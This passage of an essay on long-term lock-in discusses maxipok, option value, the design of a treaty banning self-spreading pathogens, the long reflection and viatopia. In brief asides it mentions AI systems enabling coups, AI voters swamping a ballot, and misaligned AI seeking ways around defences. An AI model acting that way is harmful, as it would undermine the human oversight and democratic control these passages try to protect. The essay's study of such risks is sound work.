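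The rule would work well if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless. Bostrom suggested this might be so because many sufficiently good civilisations would converge on the best course. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or avoid learning it. They also consider whether value has a ceiling that most decent societies would nearly reach, but suffering seems to have no such limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. They are agnostic about a third possibility, that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, but point out that different groups might divide space and use their shares differently. If a tenth of the groups used theirs perfectly and the rest achieved nothing, the future would be a tenth as good as possible, and influencing that proportion would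 be very valuable.

Readers of the EA Forum post *Against Maxipok* defended maxipok. One noted that Bostrom had called it "at best" a rule of thumb, so an occasional wrong answer does not refute it. The same reader suggested that most lock-in that made the future worse would destroy over 90% of its value, in which case preventing existential catastrophe would also prevent most harmful lock-in. Another doubted that dividing up space strengthens the case against maxipok. With 10,000 independent groups, each equally likely to use its share perfectly or waste it, the total would almost always be between 49% and 51% of the maximum, leaving little to influence except survival. This argument holds only if the groups are independent, and they might share the same mistakes if they all descended from a few societies on Earth.

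The best argument for Bostrom's rule may be political. One reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future. Someone who accepts MacAskill and Assadi's criticism could therefore still want treaties to concentrate on preventing extinction, but would have to check each treaty for side effects that the rule would miss.

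### The value of keeping options open

People who are unsure which values are right have a reason to delay any permanent decision. Suppose a society is 60% confident in its moral outlook, and the right outlook would produce a good future while a wrong one would produce nothing of value. Making its outlook permanent now is worth 60% of a good future. If another century of debate would raise its chance of being right to 90%, waiting is worth more as long as the chance of losing everything in the meantime is below one in three. If debate would raise that chance to only 65%, the acceptable risk falls to about 8%.

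Waiting risks both extinction and someone else making a worse outlook permanent first. Whether waiting is worth these risks depends largely on how fast moral understanding improves, which is hard to measure. MacAskill thinks there is a great deal left to learn. In *Better Futures*, he says people should assume they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake.

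Option value also gives people who are unsure whether the future will be good a reason to prevent extinction, since survivors can decide later what to do. But this reason holds only if the survivors can act on what they learn. Under a permanent tyranny, humanity would survive without that ability, so the option would be worthless.

The same concern affects the design of AI systems. In the LessWrong discussion of AI-enabled coups, one reader preferred systems that follow human instructions over systems with fixed values, because people could never correct fixed values that turned out to be terrible. But someone planning a coup would also want an AI system that follows any instruction, and a successful coup could permanently remove everyone else's options.

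## Can risk be held down while values and institutions stay open to change?

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an option between AI systems that follow any instruction and systems with fixed values. An institution could be open only to changes that people endorse, for example through voting or moral reflection. Voters could then change a weapons ban, but a general, hacker or ageing official could not.

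The founders would still have to protect the vote itself. Suppose eight billion people can vote on the ban, and a company then creates nine billion AI systems that would vote to lift it. If those systems get a vote, the company decides the result. The founders could restrict voting to humans, but later generations might conclude that some AI systems deserve a vote, and the rule would stop them from granting it. Moral reflection is even harder to protect, because somebody must judge whether a change of mind came from reflection or from manipulation. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an institution that allows only endorsed changes might need some of the same methods as one that locks in a particular creed.

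### A ban on one kind of pathogen

Take the earlier example of a ban on self-spreading agents, and suppose that fifteen governments with most of the world's military power run it. Its terms might be as follows:

| Matter | Term |
|---|---|
| Scope | Nobody may make or keep a self-spreading agent that would probably kill more than 100 million people if released. An annex lists known agents and methods. |
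| Detection | Automatic screening reports only suspected violations. |
| Interpretation | A court decides unclear cases. If it extends the ban to a new kind of weapon, the extension lapses after three years unless ten governments approve it. |
| Amendment | Changing the ban takes twelve of the fifteen governments, in two votes ten years apart. Changing the annex takes ten, in one vote. |
| Renewal | The ban has no end date. The inspectors' powers lapse every twenty years unless ten governments renew them. |

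Because the ban is narrow, people could change their religion, economy and form of government, and do almost any biology, without changing the ban. But it would also allow weapons that kill without spreading, and pathogens that scientists expect to kill 50 million people. Predictions about an untested pathogen could also be wrong by a factor of ten. To be sure of catching everything that would kill 100 million people, governments would have to ban anything scientists expect to kill ten million. That would mean giving up more research on vaccines and natural diseases.

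The annex lets governments respond to new discoveries without reopening the whole treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement, and its members used it in 2019 to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals.

Detection could reveal much less than Bostrom's cameras would. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Eric Drexler and colleagues, describes how people can share the answer to one question without sharing the data behind it. Encryption can let a computer check data that its operator cannot read. Other methods can limit what anyone could work out from the answer, and confirm that the data are genuine and that the computer did the agreed calculation. The scheme also settles who may change the question, for example by requiring several parties to use their keys together.

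A service called SecureDNA already applies part of this idea to companies that make DNA to order. It compares each order with a list of hazards without reading the order, and the customer cannot read the list. If laboratories placed ten million orders a year and the screening wrongly flagged one in 10,000, inspectors would open about a thousand innocent orders and never see the rest. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international nuclear specialists tried something similar. They developed equipment that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show inspectors only a red or green light. Governments never put it into regular use.

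The drawback for safety is that screening detects only what is on its list of violations. If one dangerous design in twenty resembled nothing on the list, those designs would always get through, whereas an expert reading the orders might have been suspicious. The benefit is that a later government could not search old records for dissidents. It could still try to add their activities to the list, so changing the list should require keys from at least ten of the fifteen governments. Even this would not help if the screening program had been secretly made to serve someone's interests.

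Because the court's power is limited, a new weapon would become legal after three years if the governments could not agree. But without that limit, a series of broad rulings could give the inspectors authority over most of science. A stored AI judge would apply the founders' understanding more consistently than human judges serving nine-year terms, who would bring in newer moral and scientific views, including some mistaken ones.

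### How hard should the ban be to amend?

Suppose each government has a 30% chance of supporting a harmful amendment, such as lifting the ban, and an 80% chance of supporting a useful one, such as exempting a safe vaccine. If the governments decide independently, the chance that an amendment passes a single vote depends on the threshold:

| Votes needed out of 15 | Harmful amendment passes | Useful amendment passes |
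|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 94% |
| 12 | 0.009% | 65% |
| 15 | 0.000001% | 4% |

Requiring twelve of the fifteen governments to approve an amendment seems a good compromise, because supporters of a useful amendment can try again if it fails. If governments voted every year, a useful amendment would have a 96% chance of passing within three years, while a harmful one would need about 7,600 years to have an even chance of passing. If all fifteen had to agree, a useful amendment would take 28 years on average.

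Governments do not really decide independently. In a panic, or under pressure from one great power, all fifteen might vote for the same mistake. A second vote ten years later gives the panic time to pass, though it also delays every useful change to the ban. As a similar safeguard, Sweden's parliament normally has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between.

Evidence from constitutions suggests that the formal threshold for amendment only partly determines how often they change. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2015) argues that a country's habits of amendment matter more than the difficulty of its procedure. A very strict procedure can also lead people to seek change by other means. In the United States, thirteen states with less than 5% of the population between them can block an amendment, and the last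 successful one was in 1992, but judges have continued to change what the text means in practice. If governments could hardly ever amend a weapons ban, they would have a strong reason to appoint judges who would reinterpret it.

Founders could instead make the central prohibition unamendable, as Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does for the protection of democracy and human dignity. Parliament has amended other parts of the Basic Law more than sixty times, which takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). In 1970, with three of the eight judges dissenting, it upheld one that let officials secretly intercept communications and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed.

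The German arrangement shows that a small fixed core can coexist with frequent change around it, but the core has not been tested against a determined attack, because no German majority since 1949 has tried to abolish democracy. Unamendable provisions have become common. Yaniv Roznai, in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), found them in 17% of constitutions written between 1789 and 1944, and in more than half of those written between 1989 and 2013.

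Honduras had one of the strictest presidential term limits. Its 1982 constitution allowed presidents only one term and barred any amendment of that limit. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the limit did not apply, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020), who studied presidents' attempts to evade term limits around the world, found that courts rarely stopped them and that most of the failed attempts were defeated by public opposition. An unamendable ban would therefore depend on people who still wanted it. AI enforcers could defend the ban without that support, but then nobody could correct it if the founders had got it wrong.

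### Should the ban expire?

MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a set period, such as twenty years, unless people reauthorise them. If AI greatly speeds up social change, the period could be a fixed amount of computation instead of a number of years. He cites a 1789 letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson estimated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years, and he thought the dead had no right to bind the living. This argument would fail if people stopped dying, but MacAskill suspects that over long enough periods we should treat a person's future self as a different person with their own claim.

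Madison replied that if a government expired unless renewed by a fixed date, the country might be left with no government at all. For a weapons ban, the main danger would be a lapse of this kind. If the ban came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 99% chance of success each time, it would have only an even chance of lasting about 1,400 years. Renewing it every 200 years, with the same chance of success, would extend this to about 14,000 years, but up to eight generations could be left with a bad rule.

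A further problem is that time limits can end a ban but leave surveillance in place, which is the opposite of what the founders of our treaty would want. This happened with two American laws. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. In 2001 the Patriot Act gave the government sixteen surveillance powers that were due to end in 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which finally lapsed in 2020. Two laws prove little, but officials who use a power will usually lobby to keep it, while the people a ban protects may hardly notice it.

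Britain is a more encouraging case. Since 1689 Parliament has had to keep renewing the legal basis for the army's discipline, now with a new Act every five years. This has given Parliament regular control over the army without leaving the country undefended.

The treaty therefore puts the time limit on the inspectors' powers and leaves the ban permanent. Inspectors who abused their position would risk losing it. If renewal failed, the ban would remain in law but nobody would enforce it. To avoid this, the treaty might let the inspectors continue for another five years while governments negotiated. That grace period would help in a dispute over budgets but probably not in a war between members.

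Temporary terms can also make agreement easier, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term did. MacAskill gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and permanent ones took effect nine years later. But he warns that each renewal could lead governments to spend enormous resources competing for influence over the next agreement.

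### The long reflection and viatopia

Such a treaty deals with one danger but leaves open what humanity should do once it is safe. In Ord's plan, people first reach existential security, then spend a long time considering what kind of future would be best, and only then create it. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ord said that people do not have to discover the fundamental nature of goodness yet and only need to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst.

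Proposals for how long the reflection should last range from centuries to a million years. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. In *What We Owe the Future* he thought it would be worthwhile to reflect for many centuries before people spread to other stars. He suggested encouraging many different cultures and letting people move fairly freely between them, since migration gives some evidence of which societies are better to live in. He also wanted rules to stop any one culture from conquering the rest.

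MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, viatopia, of which the long reflection is one possible form. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines it as a stage at which society has not yet reached one of the best possible futures but is heading for one, even if nobody knows what it would look like. He compares seeking it to climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, which makes sense even before you know which way to go. A viatopia might have great wealth, very low catastrophic risk, ways to avoid war, and public debates that better arguments tend to win. It would keep a wide range of futures possible and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these conditions.

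The idea does not require anyone to design a perfect society, a task MacAskill thinks people have always done badly. It also gives more guidance than fixing the most urgent problem each year, since some quick gains could rule out better futures. But his list of conditions is provisional, and much of the difficulty lies in combining them, because a wide range of possible futures includes some in which somebody overturns the conditions.

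### Who would run the waiting period?

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that the plan puts things in the wrong order. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or one dominant country, and whether to create either is the kind of decision people were supposed to reflect on first. The same applies to enhancing human minds so that they reflect better, or extending lives so that people will wait thousands of years for the results. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson adds that ordinary choices about families, work and technology combine, within decades, into changes that could not practically be reversed. He thinks preventing all of them would require a far more intrusive authority than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

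Defenders of the idea reply that people could let society change as long as they avoided steps that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answers that it is unclear whether anything except total extinction is irreversible, if people can spend unlimited effort and resources on reversing it. His objection works well against freezing society, but a waiting period could forbid far fewer acts, such as sending self-copying machines to other stars or giving one ruler permanent command of every army. People can already distinguish these from changes in fashion or family life, though they would disagree about many cases in between.

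Competition could end even this more modest waiting period. Stocker points out that if the first group to reach the stars gains a great deal, each group has a reason to leave early, and a stronger one if it expects others to leave. For the agreement to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the chance that anyone breaks it would have to be below about 0.007% a year. If star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill thinks likely, the authorities would have to prevent every launch, since they could not remove settlers afterwards. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could do this.

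MacAskill is more hopeful about shorter delays. He thinks leaders who are already powerful have little wish to gamble on a new world order. Rivals with good spies would also soon notice if one of them began to race, and could respond, which makes cooperation easier than in a contest where everyone moves only once. He also thinks future wealth will be so great that a guaranteed 80% of it would be much better for a country than an 80% chance of all of it. These are good reasons for two or three governments to cooperate for some years, but they are much weaker when thousands of private groups could launch a spacecraft.

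In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests reaching a long reflection through short steps. During a very rapid advance in AI, the leading country would pause development for one month. With better AI advice by then, its leaders could decide whether to pause for another month, and later for several. Similarly, a constitutional convention might adopt a world constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. This approach uses lock-in escape velocity for a good purpose, and no one has to agree at the start to wait for centuries.

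The approach also answers part of Hanson's worry about who would control the waiting period. He fears that people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and that a small group could block change forever if ending the wait required a broad consensus. With short terms, the people in charge would need regular consent to continue. But even if each monthly renewal had a 99% chance of success, a pause would have only an even chance of lasting about six years. Reflection lasting thousands of years would need much longer terms, and a reader of MacAskill's post observed that making constitutions last longer and longer is itself a gradual slide into lock-in. Another reader warned that opponents of any pause would resist even a one-month pause because they would see it as the first step to a permanent one.

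Waiting could also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, trade and engineering have punished false beliefs and rewarded careful reasoning. Without growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, and would use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. The essay's author knew of no great advance made in Japan while it was closed to most foreigners, but the Japanese mathematician Seki Takakazu worked with determinants in 1683, about as early as anyone in Europe. The essay also admits that MacAskill's proposal does not clearly forbid economic growth. The essay recommends reflecting while growing and settling space, which would avoid stagnation but allow early settlers to make permanent decisions before the debate was over.

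### Would reflection lead people to agree?

Stocker doubts that there is a single answer to find. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some good ways of life exclude one another. His example is classical and Christian ideals, which Europeans have failed to reconcile in two thousand years. Philosophers in the waiting period might also defend whatever made their own society possible, as Aristotle defended slavery. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is even less confident. It argues that people are bad at philosophy and do not realise how bad, so they need a long process of improvement that may never succeed.

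MacAskill shares some of these doubts. In one of the *Better Futures* essays, he and Moorhouse say most people are unlikely to reach the correct moral view and act on it, even under good conditions. They are more hopeful that some people would, and that groups with different values would then bargain. People who wanted different futures could each get some of what they cared about most without full agreement.

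The bargain could depend heavily on when people make it. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life is easy to satisfy today, and might happily leave distant galaxies to others. Once everyone is extremely rich, the same person may want as many galaxies as possible. People also do not yet know what they would want after long reflection, which gives them a reason to accept a fair procedure before they find out. This suggests settling the procedure for dividing resources early and leaving the moral conclusions until later. But the agreement would have to last through the whole period of reflection, and would face all the difficulties of a lasting treaty.

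A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that a society should always remain open to improvement, because one that passed through viatopia and then committed to a single grand vision might have mistaken a narrow outcome for a splendid one. This seems right where staying open sacrifices little. But if two groups wanted to use the same galaxy in incompatible ways, keeping both options open forever would mean that neither could use it.

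### Protection that needs less central power

A lapse in a weapons ban would matter less if the banned weapon could do less harm. Governments and companies can reduce the harm without deciding how people should live or watching what they do. Ord mentions systems that would detect a released bioweapon early, and wants developers to treat preventing catastrophic misuse as part of the normal cost of a new technology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed "active shields", automated defences against dangerous self-copying machines. Others have since argued for developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

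For pathogens, some of this technology exists. Certain ultraviolet lamps can kill airborne germs in occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that such lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98%. Well-fitting masks and better ventilation also help. Suppose each infected person would normally infect six others, and three independent measures each cut transmission by half. Each infected person would then infect 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak would die out regardless of who released the pathogen or why.

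An attacker could look for a pathogen that infected twelve people per case. The same defences would leave 1.5 new infections per case, so the outbreak would grow. Defences therefore have to keep improving, and they protect only where people install and maintain them. They also do little against dangers such as misaligned AI, which could look for ways around them.

Refuges would protect against extinction even if defences failed. A few hundred people could live in a sealed shelter with food, tools and medical supplies, and hand over to a new group every few months. They would have to be inside before anybody detected the outbreak, since a pathogen that spread silently could enter with latecomers. Nick Beckstead was cautious about the value of refuges in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), because bunkers, submarines and isolated communities already give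 some people similar protection. Refuges also would not protect the billions of people outside.

These measures can nevertheless make a flexible ban much safer. If a forbidden pathogen had a 1% chance of escaping each year and every escape ended civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. Defences that contained nine in ten escapes would extend that period to about 690 years. They would also make it less dangerous to let voters change the ban, since one bad decision would be less likely to be fatal.

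### Closing the rule that keeps the rest open

If a society lets its voters abolish voting, a single vote can end all later ones. Forbidding them to do so prevents this but closes one matter to change. In 1969 the legal philosopher Alf Ross discussed a related puzzle, in which a constitution can change only by procedure A and a country uses A to replace it with procedure B. The new rule then draws its authority from a rule it contradicts, which Ross considered logically impossible unless there was a higher rule above both. Legislatures amend their amendment procedures anyway, but Ross's higher rule could not itself be amended.

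Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law has this problem in practice, because it does not list itself among the things that parliament may not change. A majority could try to repeal the clause and then abolish democracy, though most German lawyers believe that the clause implicitly protects itself. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether that constitution would have to respect the principles that Article 79(3) protects.

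A rule that everything must expire is no easier to protect. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were free to review it, and they used that freedom to make it permanent. To prevent that in our treaty, the founders could forbid any renewal of the inspectors' powers for more than twenty years and have AI enforcers uphold the limit, but this would lock in the limit itself. Future generations could adopt any inspection policy for twenty years at a time, but they could never promise a rival more, even if the rival would disarm only in exchange for a permanent promise.

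So the designs reduce how much is closed to change, but some things remain fixed. Getting a fixed renewal date or voting procedure wrong is much less dangerous than getting a fixed religion or ruler wrong, because people can still correct most other mistakes. Making the ban on the pathogen permanent is also fairly safe, provided that the ban stays narrow and its enforcers remain accountable.

This seems a good compromise over a few centuries, but it does not work over a million years, because an even chance of survival would require the yearly chance of wrongly lifting the ban to stay below seven in ten million. Even with the favourable voting figures above, a single vote that required twelve governments to agree would carry more than a hundred times that risk. Founders who wanted the ban to last that long would have to make it almost impossible to lift, or hope that defences eventually became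 so good that lifting it did no harm.
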